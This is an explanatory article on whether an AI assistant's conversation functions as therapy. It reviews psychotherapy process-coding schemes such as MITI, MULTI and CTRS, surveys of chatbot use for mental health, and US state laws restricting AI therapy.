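# Measuring when an AI assistant's conversation functions as a therapeutic intervention

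## Therapy, assistants and the coding of conversations

Psychotherapy is the treatment of mental and emotional problems through conversation with a trained practitioner. Since the 1940s, researchers have recorded therapists at work and labelled what they do, remark by remark. Many people now describe panic, grief or sleeplessness to general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These systems are not licensed to treat anyone, and their makers offer them for writing, searching and coding. Some of their replies resemble what therapists say. The labelling methods are an obvious candidate for identifying when such a conversation works as a therapeutic intervention, though they were not designed for this.

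The American Psychological Association's *Recognition of Psychotherapy Effectiveness* (2014) defines psychotherapy as "the informed and intentional application of clinical methods and interpersonal stances". An interpersonal stance is a way of treating the client, such as with warmth or curiosity. The full definition, which the University of Basel's *Psychotherapy Research* reproduces, adds that the methods and stances must come from established psychological principles and that their purpose is to help people change how they behave, think or feel in ways they themselves want. Because the definition depends on what the practitioner knows and intends, therapy that fails to help the client still counts as psychotherapy.

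### What researchers do with a session

Outcome research studies whether people get better after therapy. If a clinic offers twelve sessions for panic attacks, an outcome researcher might count the clients' attacks before the first session and after the last, then compare the change with that of people still on the waiting list. EABP's *Outcome Research* (2023) describes the aim as evidence that the people who come for therapy "actually get better". Such studies have shown that many treatments work better than no treatment on average, but not what in the sessions caused the improvement.

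Process research studies what happens in therapy sessions, including what the client and therapist talk about, what the therapist does, in what style and how well. Some process researchers only describe sessions, while others also test whether sessions with more of a particular ingredient lead to better outcomes, which requires both process and outcome data. In *Beyond Intuition*, Lebow and Jenkins distinguish two ways of measuring process. The simpler is to give the client or therapist a questionnaire about what happened, and the other is to transcribe a recording of the session and code it. They report that Leslie Greenberg, a leading researcher on experiential therapy, likens the goal of such work to a periodic table of the basic elements of therapy.

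Coding a session requires a coding scheme, which is a manual that defines categories or scales and gives rules for doubtful cases. The coder goes through the transcript turn by turn, where a turn is everything one speaker says before the other speaks again, and marks each therapeutic act, which is anything the manual lists as a therapist's intervention. If a client describes a bad night and the therapist answers "So you lie there going over the meeting", the coder would probably mark a reflection, a statement that restates the client's meaning. Adding up the marks gives behaviour counts. Many schemes also include global ratings, each a single score for a quality such as empathy over the whole session, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7.

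According to the Psychotherapy Bulletin, most research on how therapy sessions unfold from moment to moment has relied on neutral coders, either trained people or a computer program that codes the text. In one study the Bulletin describes, 18 clients and their therapists did the rating themselves, judging moment by moment how effective a single session was. A conversation with an AI system is already text, so nobody has to transcribe it, but there is no therapist to ask afterwards what a remark was meant to do.

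Researchers and teachers made coding schemes to use in trials, training and supervision. In a trial that compares two treatments, the investigators must show that each group of therapists delivered its assigned treatment and did not use the other. A trainee learns faster from a count of questions and reflections than from a general impression. A supervisor who cannot sit in on sessions can score a recording. In all these uses, the people who wrote the schemes already knew that the conversation was therapy, because a therapist was holding it with a client in a clinic. They needed to find out which therapy it was, or how good it was, so they did not need a test that distinguishes therapy from other conversations.

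Schemes also differ in what they set out to record, and the differences carry over to any use of them on an AI system. A descriptive scheme registers that an act occurred and passes no judgement on it. A measure of adherence records how far the therapist did what a given treatment prescribes. A measure of competence records how skilfully the therapist did it. (The Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions, for example, is descriptive, while the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale is a measure of competence.)

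A treatment manual for panic may tell the therapist to work with a client to test the belief that a racing heart means a heart attack, perhaps by having the client run on the spot and watch what happens. A therapist who does this adheres to the manual, but doing it while the client is in tears about something else shows little competence. Another therapist might drop the exercise and respond to the tears with great skill, showing more competence but less adherence. Description is easiest to apply to a conversation outside the clinic, since a coder can look for reflections in any text. Adherence requires a prescribed treatment to compare the conversation with, and an AI system that somebody has opened to write a letter is not following one.

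### Assistants and therapy chatbots

People discuss distress with two kinds of AI system, assistants and therapy chatbots. An assistant is a general-purpose system that its maker does not sell as a mental health product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A therapy chatbot is a system that its maker built and offers for mental health support. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between general tools not designed for counselling and products marketed for mental health, such as Woebot and Replika. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) groups Replika with companion apps, which offer company rather than treatment.

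Therapy chatbots and general-purpose assistants can differ greatly in design. Ash, a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI, runs on a model that the company trained on de-identified psychotherapy data and then adjusted using experts' annotations. A separate program monitors the user's messages for signs of suicide risk and can display a banner with crisis contacts. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) put 30 questions about suicide to Ash and to three versions of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5, a hundred times each. The GPT-5 models answered directly in 54 to 68% of runs on average, and Ash, tested without the separate program, in 11%. On the questions that clinicians had rated as very low in risk, the GPT-5 models always answered directly, while Ash did so only about 5% of the time. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and answering a low-risk question directly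 is not a fault in an assistant, but the comparison does show that two systems can respond very differently to the same words.

A company's description of its product is a poor guide to what happens in a given conversation. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, suspect that some chatbots already deliver what would count as therapy while their makers deny it to avoid regulators, and that others promise therapy but deliver nothing backed by evidence. They add that any chatbot may behave differently after an update. If they are right, finding out whether a chatbot is providing therapy requires examining its conversations.

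### How many people bring distress to a chatbot

Bodner and colleagues found that published estimates of the share of AI users who use AI for mental health support range from 3 to 70%. Their own pooled figure of 27% deserves some caution because it combines surveys that defined such support differently or not at all, and mixes percentages of AI users with percentages of all respondents. The five polls that verified who was answering average 19%, while the fourteen online polls with no reported verification average 36%. Bodner and colleagues warn that bots may have supplied a good part of the unverified responses.

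The most reliable recent figures come from three nationally representative US surveys: one by the Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), one by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), and one of young people by the research institute RAND (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 2026). A much larger survey of school students in England, led by Hannah Okechukwu at Oxford, gives a far lower figure (Dolan, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026).

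| Source | Who answered, and when | Use of chatbots they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | For emotional support | 10% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February to March 2026 | For mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in the US, November 2025 | For mental health advice, ever | 19.2% |
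| Dolan, on the Oxford survey | 24,132 students in England, February to May 2025 | For mental health support, past year, general-purpose chatbots only | 2.7% |

Pew and KFF polled American adults within a week of each other, so timing explains little of the gap between Pew's 10% and KFF's 16%. KFF's question also included people who looked up symptoms or compared treatments. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns as one might with a companion, the share was 9%, close to Pew's. Age makes more difference than wording. In KFF's poll, 28% of adults under 30 had used AI for their mental health, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over.

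Chatbot use is also rising among young people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a rate of 19.2%, up from 13.1% in its previous survey and close to the 19.8% who said they had received professional counselling. McBain and colleagues estimate that the 19.2% represents about 8.2 million people. About 63% of these users had told no one about it.

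The English figure is harder to reconcile with these. The students answered in the spring of 2025, about when RAND got its 13.1%. Wording probably explains part of the difference. RAND asked about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, while the English students chose from a list of mental health supports that included chatbots and clinical services. A fourteen-year-old who asked ChatGPT about exam nerves could truthfully say yes to RAND's question and still not choose chatbots from the English list. The English schools were also not a random sample, and nearly 8,000 students stopped before they reached the question. The Oxford team asked only about general-purpose chatbots, whereas the RAND survey did not separate those from chatbots designed for therapy, as Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) points out.

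Some published figures are higher, but most of them measure something else. Ueda and colleagues found that 35% of 1,805 American adults under 50 used AI for their mental health in a typical week, but they recruited from a commercial online panel and say the sample does not represent the country. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that a third of British people use AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction. eWeek's headline, *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), counted all three uses as therapy. The better polls suggest a figure somewhere between a tenth and a sixth for American adults, and about a fifth for the young.

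### An email to a manager

Even a careful survey will miss some of these conversations, because people answer according to why they opened the assistant. Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from AI commonly starts by accident during a task, as when a worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. It is hard to doubt that this happens, but their evidence that it is the usual route is thin, because it relies on an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, who may not resemble other users.

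The following invented case can be used to try out the measures. A user asks an assistant for help wording an email to a manager and mentions in passing months of panic and bad sleep. The assistant replies: "That sounds exhausting. Does the panic come before meetings or after? Slow breathing can help, so try in for four and out for six. Here is a draft of the email."

A coder using a descriptive scheme would record that the first sentence expresses sympathy, the second explores when the symptom occurs, and the third teaches a skill. Only the fourth does what the user asked for, and a kind colleague could have written all four. A rater of competence might criticize the assistant for asking a good question and then recommending breathing without waiting for the answer. There is no treatment plan to adhere to, and we can't tell from the text whether the user slept better that week.

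The case also doesn't fit neatly into the categories that researchers have begun to propose. According to epocrates, McBain and colleagues suggested in August 2026 that future monitoring of AI conversations should separate crisis talk, clinically framed requests for help, and broad emotional or interpersonal use. The user in the example reports months of symptoms, which sounds clinical, but asks for an email.

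A measure of whether something therapeutic happened in a conversation must be both reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which different coders, or the same coder on different days, give the same conversation the same codes or scores. Validity is the degree to which those codes or scores reflect what the measure is named after. Reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, two coders can agree completely that the assistant taught a breathing exercise, even if the user skipped that line, copied the draft the assistant had written and closed the window.

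## What it means for a conversation to function as therapy

The phrase "functions as therapy" has at least four senses, which concern a conversation's form, purpose, reception and effect. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happened in the email conversation and still disagree about whether it was therapy. One might point to the breathing exercise, which a therapist might have taught in the same words, and the other might reply that the user only wanted an email.

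A conversation is therapy in form if it contains therapeutic acts, such as reflections, interpretations or the teaching of a skill, regardless of who produced the words or why. Raters need only a transcript and a coding scheme to check this.

A conversation is therapy in purpose if the speaker means to treat the other person, or if the maker of the system built or advertised it for treatment. A researcher can ask a therapist what she was trying to do, but philosophers disagree about whether an AI system has intentions. For an assistant, researchers can instead examine how its maker advertises it, which uses the maker prohibits in its terms, and how the maker trained and instructed the model. That evidence can conflict. For example, a company might write in its terms that the product is not for treatment but also train the model on hundreds of examples of how to calm someone who is panicking.

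Reception is how the person uses the conversation. If they bring a problem they want treated and follow the advice they get, the conversation is therapy in reception, whatever the speaker or maker intended. The surveys of chatbot use come closest to measuring this, because they asked people what they had used a chatbot for. Reception can change partway through a conversation, as when someone asks for help with an email and then starts venting.

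A conversation is therapy in effect if it changes the person's symptoms or functioning, meaning how well they sleep, work and get on with others. That change has to be measured against what would have happened without the conversation, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better a week later whatever they did. So a transcript can't show an effect, and following up a single user rarely can either. Researchers need a comparison group, like the waiting list in an outcome study. The effect can also be harmful, as when a conversation leaves someone more frightened of their own heartbeat.

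None of these senses alone matches ordinary usage. A definition based on form would include a friend who listens well, and one based on purpose would let a company largely settle the question through what it writes on its website. A definition based on reception would include any hairdresser whose customers confide in them, and one based on effect would include a pay rise. The American Psychological Association's definition combines form and purpose but leaves out effect.

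### Five hard cases

The senses come apart most clearly in cases where people's intuitions differ.

| Case | Form | Purpose | Reception | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant drafts an email and suggests slow breathing | Yes, briefly | No | No, at the time | Unknown |
| ELIZA, a chat program of the 1960s | Yes, crudely | No | Perhaps, for some users | Unknown |
| Self-help workbook for depression | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some readers |
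| Licensed therapist whose client does not change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently none |
| Assistant says it is no therapist, then runs a thought-challenging exercise | Yes | Disputed | Depends on the user | Unknown |

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords, matched the sentence to a pattern, and rearranged its pieces into a reply, changing "my" to "your". Its best-known script imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who relied heavily on reflecting what clients said. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman writes that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA repeats the statement in the second person. Someone coding the transcript by its words alone would have to label that reply a reflection.

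Weizenbaum wanted to study communication between people and machines in ordinary language, and he had his program play a therapist for convenience. A therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world, so the program did not need any knowledge of it. In the same year, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues published a similar program but proposed it as a treatment for hospitals that were short of therapists.

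Most of the evidence on how people responded to ELIZA is anecdotal. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Her request shows that she wanted privacy, but it doesn't show that the conversation functioned as therapy, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

A self-help workbook is almost the reverse of ELIZA, because it can have a therapeutic purpose, reception and effect while lacking most of the form of therapy. Its author writes it to help people treat themselves, readers buy it for that reason, and trials have found that some workbooks reduce depression. A coder would still find little to mark, since the book teaches skills and asks questions but has no conversational turns in which to reflect what a reader has just said.

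With the licensed therapist only the effect is in doubt. Suppose a client attends twenty weekly sessions and scores the same on a depression questionnaire at the end as at the start. Most people would say that the therapy had failed, which implies that it was therapy. (The unchanged score does not prove that the sessions did nothing, either, since the client might otherwise have got worse.)

The assistant that denies being a therapist is the hardest of the five cases. For example, a user writes that everyone at work knows they are about to be fired. The assistant replies that it is not a therapist, then asks what evidence supports the thought, what evidence counts against it, what else could explain the colleagues' behaviour, and how strongly the user now believes the thought on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a standard exercise in cognitive therapy, which works on the beliefs behind a person's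 distress. The disclaimer doesn't change the form of the conversation. It is only weak evidence about purpose, because the company that trained the model to give the disclaimer also trained the model that produced the exercise. The disclaimer may lead some users to take the exercise less seriously, but others will skip over it. If the user's rating falls from 90 to 50, their belief has weakened during the conversation, but this doesn't show that their symptoms have changed.

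Reception can even happen after the conversation ends. The user who wanted the email may lie awake three nights later, remember the breathing exercise and try it, which would not appear in the transcript.

### Legal definitions

Several US states now restrict AI therapy, so their lawmakers have had to choose among these senses to define it. They mostly define therapy by its purpose, with some elements of form. None of the statutes below defines it by whether the treatment works.

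The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, effective 1 August 2025, prohibits companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health". The words "provided to" mean that the definition depends on the purpose of the service.

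The Illinois act also defines a separate term, "therapeutic communication", to limit what licensed professionals may hand over to AI. The term covers only interactions "conducted in a clinical or professional setting" and intended to address a mental health concern. The act's examples, which resemble a short coding scheme, include reflecting a client's thoughts or emotions, giving behavioural feedback, and "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy". A sympathetic sentence from an assistant, read by someone at home, does not meet the definition just because it resembles one of these examples.

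It is less clear how the Illinois definition of therapy applies to a general-purpose assistant, partly because "improve" is a broad word. If a user asks for help with panic and gets a breathing exercise, one could argue that the company provided a service to improve the user's mental health, or that it provided a general tool and the purpose was the user's own. The act does not specify whether to judge the product or the single reply. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A broad test of purpose needs these exceptions because pastors and fellow sufferers also comfort and advise people, with much the same aim as a therapist. An assistant could hardly qualify as peer support, which the act reserves for people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction.

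Nevada's law took effect a month before Illinois's. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), a company may not offer an AI system "specifically programmed to provide a service or experience" that would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person". To apply this, a court has to imagine a person doing what the system does, so the comparison is one of form. The words "specifically programmed" limit the rule to systems set up for that purpose. A separate rule prohibits companies from stating or implying, directly or through the system's output, that the system can provide such care or is a therapist. The maker of the assistant in the thought-challenging case could cite the assistant's general purpose as a defense under the first rule and the disclaimer as a defense under the second. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000, compared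 with $10,000 in Illinois.

Utah regulates these products without prohibiting them. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires the supplier of a "mental health chatbot" to disclose that the chatbot is not human, prohibits selling what users write, and restricts advertising inside the conversation. These rules apply to a product if its conversations resemble the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist, and if "a supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe" that it can provide therapy or help a user manage a mental health condition.

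Utah's reasonable-person test depends on what a sensible observer would expect of the product, so neither the company's stated intention nor a particular user's belief is decisive. Utah's definition is therefore more likely than those in Illinois and Nevada to cover a general-purpose assistant. So many people already use AI for mental health advice that it is not strange to believe ChatGPT can help someone manage anxiety. But the Utah Code classifies products, so a court ruling that ChatGPT is a mental health chatbot would not show which of its conversations were therapeutic. The definition also covers only systems trained on data, which excludes ELIZA.

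California nearly adopted a law modelled on Illinois's, and the bill narrowed as it went through the legislature. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026) summarises an April version that would have prohibited using, advertising or offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. Under the final text, reproduced in the legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), companies could not "advertise or otherwise purport to offer psychotherapy services" through companion chatbots. AI also could not communicate with patients as part of psychotherapy services without a professional's review, unless federal regulators had cleared the tool for that use.

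The final California text has no counterpart to the Illinois entry on emotional support, reassurance and empathy. It excludes "general wellness education, instruction, or guidance" that aims at overall well-being rather than at treating a specific disorder or concern. The same slow-breathing instructions from the same clinic would therefore have counted as psychotherapeutic communication if they were meant to treat panic, but not if they were meant for general well-being.

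Professional associations of psychologists, therapists and counsellors supported California's SB 903. The main objection from industry came from TechNet, which represents technology companies. It argued that requiring a clinician's review would slow down the intake and screening tools that help patients reach care (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB903*).

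Federal law also defines medical devices by their purpose. Software can count as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration's rule on intended use (21 CFR 801.4) defines the term as the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling". "Objective" means that the agency can infer intent from the firm's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, so a disclaimer is one piece of evidence among several.

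*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 10 November 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Counting Utah, at least eight states restrict AI therapy in some way. Utah is presumably not on the list because its law permits the chatbots. "Ban" is a strong word for the laws in Illinois and Nevada. They restrict what companies may offer and claim, and neither makes it an offence for a person to talk to ChatGPT about panic attacks.

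A count of therapeutic acts could be evidence under some of these laws, but it could not settle a case under any of them. It could help show that a product's conversations resemble a therapist's, as Utah's definition requires, or that a human who said the same things would be practising a profession, as Nevada's requires.

### The argument behind process coding

Anyone who uses a coding scheme to find therapy in an assistant's transcripts relies on roughly the following argument.

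1. Therapy consists of recognisable acts.
2. A coding scheme identifies those acts in a transcript.
3. A conversation that contains enough of those acts functions as therapy.

If all three premises hold, a researcher can tell from transcripts alone when an assistant's conversation functions as therapy. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

A critic of the idea that therapy consists of acts can reply that therapy is an arrangement between two people, and that the acts are only the visible part of it. Client and therapist agree on what the problem is and what they will do about it, and they meet repeatedly. The therapist remembers what the client said last month and answers to a licensing board. An interpretation in the tenth session draws on the previous nine, whereas a stranger who said the same thing would be guessing. The alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and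 their agreement on goals and tasks, may also help the client more than any technique. A defender of the idea can answer that therapists build an alliance through acts, which a good enough manual could also list.

Studies that link therapists' coded acts to clients' later symptoms could help resolve this dispute. If clients with equally strong alliances improve more when their therapists do more of some act, that would support the view that the acts matter in their own right. If clients improve just as much when investigators remove an act from a treatment, at least that act was not essential.

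Acts are hard to identify because many of them depend on what the speaker is trying to do, which the coder has to infer. "Does the panic come before meetings or after?" could be the start of an exploration of the symptom, or a polite question before the assistant starts on the draft. In a recording from a clinic, the setting resolves the doubt, since therapists ask such questions for clinical reasons. An assistant's transcript lacks that setting, so a coder who interprets the question as a therapist's has assumed part of what the coding was supposed to find out.

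Agreement between coders is the relevant evidence, provided it is measured on assistants' transcripts as well as therapy sessions. A particularly useful test would hide from the coders whether a therapist, a friend or a program had produced each remark. If agreement then fell sharply, that would mean the coders had been relying on the setting as well as the words. High agreement would still not show that the codes measure what they are meant to measure.

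The premise about "enough" acts is the weakest of the three. Because the coding schemes were applied only to therapy, there was no reason to specify how many acts are enough. The answer also depends on how one counts. An act profile gives the share of turns in which each act occurs. The assistant has only one turn in the email conversation, so every act in it scores 100%. If a therapist speaks 80 times in a session and explores symptoms in 24 of those turns, exploration scores only 30%. The email conversation therefore looks far more therapeutic by share of turns, even though the session has 24 turns with exploration and the email conversation has one.

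Friends, teachers and helpline volunteers also perform many of these acts. A threshold is useful only if therapy sessions usually fall above it and other supportive conversations usually fall below it. To test a threshold, researchers would have to code both kinds of conversation with the same scheme and measure how much the scores overlap.

Even with a workable threshold, the conclusion would mean something different in each sense of "functions as therapy". In the sense of form, the conclusion is fairly modest and true almost by definition. In the sense of purpose, it does not follow, as ELIZA shows, although a high rate of therapeutic acts across thousands of conversations might be evidence of what the maker designed the system to do. To assess reception, researchers would have to examine the user's side of the conversation or ask the user. The therapist whose client does not change is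 a counterexample to any strict claim about effect. People may still tend to improve more after conversations that contain more of these acts, but testing this requires data on the users' symptoms as well as the transcripts.

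## The main coding schemes and what each one counts

The choice of coding manual limits what a coder can find. With some manuals, coders label single remarks, and with others they go through a whole session and then score it. In the table, an utterance is roughly one complete thought, so a turn can contain several.

| Scheme | What the coder labels or scores | Describes or judges | What it leaves out |
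|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal response modes | Each utterance by either speaker | Describes | Topic, tone, skill |
| Hill's category system | Each utterance by the counsellor | Describes | The client's words, skill |
| Motivational Interviewing Skill Code | Utterances by both speakers, and the whole session | Both | Techniques from other therapies |
| Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) | The counsellor's utterances, and a 20-minute excerpt | Mostly judges | The client's words, anything off the topic of change |
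| Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions (MULTI) | 60 items, each for the whole session | Describes | When an act occurred, skill |
| Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) | The whole session | Judges | Techniques from other therapies, how often an act occurred |
| Observer-rated alliance | The whole session | Judges | Most of the therapist's techniques |

### Labels for single acts

The American psychologist William Stiles developed the most general of these schemes. As a graduate student in 1969, he learned from his supervisor, Jerry Goodman, to sort a helper's responses into six modes, such as questions and advice. He later identified the principles behind the list and used them to add two more modes. In *Verbal Response Modes and Psychotherapeutic Technique*, Stiles (1979) applied the scheme to therapists from three contrasting schools: client-centred, gestalt and psychoanalytic.

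The coder answers three questions about each utterance, which *Describing Talk* (Stiles, 1992) sets out in full. Is it about the speaker's experience or the listener's? Does the speaker have to presume to know what the listener thinks, feels or ought to do? Does the speaker take a private point of view, or one that the listener shares? Each question has two possible answers, and each of the eight combinations is a mode.

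For example, "Go fishing" is an advisement because it expresses the speaker's idea from the speaker's point of view, and the speaker presumes to know what the listener should do. "You want to go fishing" is a reflection because it is about the listener, takes the listener's point of view, and the speaker presumes to know the listener's wish. "Do you want to go fishing?" is a question, and "I want to go fishing" is a disclosure. The other four modes are edification (a statement of fact), confirmation (agreement, disagreement or something shared), acknowledgment (such as "mm-hm") and interpretation (explaining or judging the listener from the speaker's point of view).

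The coder labels every utterance twice, once for its grammatical form and once for its intent. A doctor who asks "Would you roll up your sleeve?" is using the form of a question to give an instruction.

Stiles limits intent to what the speaker openly conveys, so coders don't have to read the speaker's mind. "I feel cold" may be a hint to close the window, but the coder normally records only a disclosure, because the speaker hasn't asked for anything. Coders need to understand a remark only about as well as its intended listener does, and they can understand an assistant's reply that well without deciding whether the assistant has intentions.

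Researchers have applied the modes to letters, political speeches and television advertisements as well as therapy, so the scheme is easy to apply to an assistant. But every intelligible utterance has a mode, so finding these modes in a conversation is not evidence of therapy. At most, a particular mix of modes might be typical of therapists.

Clara Hill's 1978 category system covers only counsellors' remarks. It makes finer distinctions among the things counsellors often do, separating open from closed questions and restatements from reflections. The other ten of its 14 categories are interpretation, confrontation, approval and reassurance, information, direct guidance, self-disclosure, minimal encouragers, silence, remarks about the client's nonverbal behaviour, and everything else.

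Hill later organised counsellors' skills into a training model with three stages: exploration, insight and action. Researchers can code a counsellor's use of these skills and examine what the client does next. *Psychotherapy Process in the Exploration Stage* (Goates-Jones, 2004) found that clients were more likely to talk about their inner experience after the therapist reflected feelings or asked an open question about them.

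By the 1980s there were enough of these schemes to question whether they recorded the same acts. In *Primary Therapist Response Modes*, Elliott, Hill and colleagues (1987) compared six of them on seven therapy sessions from contrasting approaches. They merged the finer categories until all six schemes were equally coarse. Six acts then appeared in every scheme: questions, information, advice, reflections, interpretations and self-disclosures. Agreement between schemes on these acts was moderate to strong. Each therapist also used a distinct mix of them.

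The study is fairly good evidence that the six categories are more than one researcher's invention, although Hill and Stiles co-wrote it and so were partly testing their own schemes. The evidence that the mix depends on the type of therapy is weaker. With seven sessions for seven approaches, a difference between approaches could be a difference between the individual therapists. All seven sessions were therapy, so the study doesn't show how a friend or an assistant would have scored.

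### Counts and quality ratings in motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling, first developed to treat addiction, in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing. Its practitioners call a client's statements in favour of change "change talk" and statements in favour of staying the same "sustain talk".

The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code dates from 1997. *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2003) describes it as a method for judging the quality of motivational interviewing from recordings. Coders label what both the client and the counsellor say, so a researcher can check whether change talk tends to follow a reflection. But coding is slow, and an early version of the manual required a coder to go through each tape at least three times. *Motivational Interviewing Skill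 Code (MISC) 2.5* (Houck, Moyers and colleagues) later merged the scheme with a related one and replaced its seven-point ratings with five-point ones.

The MITI, the most widely used of these measures, covers only the counsellor. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, recommend coding a random 20-minute segment of a recording. The coder counts ten kinds of act and gives four global ratings.

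Two of the ten acts are reflections. A simple reflection adds little to what the client said, while a complex one adds substantial meaning or emphasis. If a client complains angrily about a relative's third speeding ticket in three months, "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection and "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one. Open and closed questions share a single code.

Three codes cover what the counsellor tells the client. Giving Information covers information offered neutrally. Persuade covers attempts to change the client's mind, and advice or tips offered without leaving the choice to the client. Persuade with Permission covers the same things when the client asked for them, or when the counsellor asked permission first or made clear that the client may ignore them.

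The remaining four codes are Affirm (specific praise for a client's strengths or efforts), Seeking Collaboration, Emphasising Autonomy, and Confront. The first three count as adherent to motivational interviewing, while Confront and Persuade count as non-adherent. The other codes count as neither. When coders are unsure which code applies, default rules usually direct them away from the codes most important to the method. For example, a reflection that might be either simple or complex counts as simple.

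The coder gives each global rating on a scale of 1 to 5, starting from 3 and moving up or down. The scales for cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk measure how the counsellor handles the client's arguments for and against changing. Partnership measures how far the counsellor shares power with the client. Empathy measures how well the counsellor grasps the client's point of view, and Moyers and colleagues tell coders not to confuse it with sympathy or warmth. A 5 for empathy requires evidence that the counsellor understood what the client meant but had not yet said.

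The coder must also know in advance what change the conversation is meant to bring about, and that change has to be a behaviour, such as drinking less. This seriously limits the scheme's use for conversations about distress. Feeling less panic is a change in an internal state, so the two ratings about change talk would have no clear target. The counts and the other two ratings can still help assess basic counselling skills.

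To see how the final scores work, suppose that in a 20-minute excerpt about drinking, a counsellor makes 12 simple and 9 complex reflections and asks 14 questions. The coder gives 3 for cultivating change talk and 4 for each of the other global ratings.

| Score | Calculation | Fair | Good | Invented session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | (partnership + empathy) ÷ 2 | 3.5 | 4 | (4 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4 |
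| Technical | (cultivating change talk + softening sustain talk) ÷ 2 | 3 | 4 | (3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5 |
| Percentage of complex reflections | complex reflections ÷ all reflections | 40% | 50% | 9 ÷ 21 = 43% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | all reflections ÷ questions | 1:1 | 2:1 | 21 ÷ 14 = 1.5:1 |

This counsellor's relational score is good and the other three are fair, but the margins are thin. If the coder had been unsure about one complex reflection and coded it as simple, the percentage of complex reflections would have fallen to 8 out of 21, or 38%, which is below the fair threshold.

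Moyers and colleagues based the thresholds on expert opinion and warn that they lack data to validate them, although they consider the evidence good enough to keep the ones for complex reflections and for the ratio. Gates, Phythian and Britt (2026) are more sceptical in *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of motivational interviewing for vets. They cite several studies in which clients talked and behaved as the theory predicts even though their practitioners had missed the thresholds.

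Trained people often miss the MITI thresholds. *Brief Motivational Workplace Intervention to Reduce Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Consumption* (Fornell-Villalobos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested coaches who had taken a six-week course and received weekly supervision. Across 41 recorded sessions, the coaches' average technical score (3.23) and percentage of complex reflections (42%) met the "fair" threshold, but their relational score and ratio of reflections to questions did not. An assistant that missed a MITI threshold would not necessarily be doing worse than a trained person.

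### Scores for a whole session

*The Multitheoretical List Of Therapeutic Interventions (MULTI)* (McCarthy and Barber, 2009) is the first report on a scheme that covers many schools of therapy at once. The scheme's 60 items describe, mostly without jargon, things a therapist might do. They are grouped under eight headings: psychodynamic, process-experiential, cognitive, interpersonal, behavioural, dialectical behavioural, person-centred, and common factors (what most therapies share). The rater judges how characteristic each item was of the session, so the result is 60 ratings rather than a list of labelled remarks.

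The MULTI is not tied to one school of therapy, so it suits an assistant that may mix techniques from several. But a rating of how characteristic a technique was doesn't show whether it was used twice at length or ten times in passing, or what the client had just said. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found the items difficult to apply turn by turn, so it condenses them into ten broader categories for labelling turns.

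Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote the CTRS in 1980 to judge competence in cognitive therapy. An expert reviews a session and scores 11 items from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66. Researchers have commonly treated 40 as the minimum for competence. Some items would apply to any counsellor, such as understanding the client and working collaboratively. Others are specific to cognitive therapy or to the way its sessions run, such as setting an agenda, pacing the session, focusing on the client's key thoughts, and assigning homework. A therapist of another school could therefore give excellent treatment and score poorly, and so could an assistant, since it has no reason to set an agenda for someone who has asked one question.

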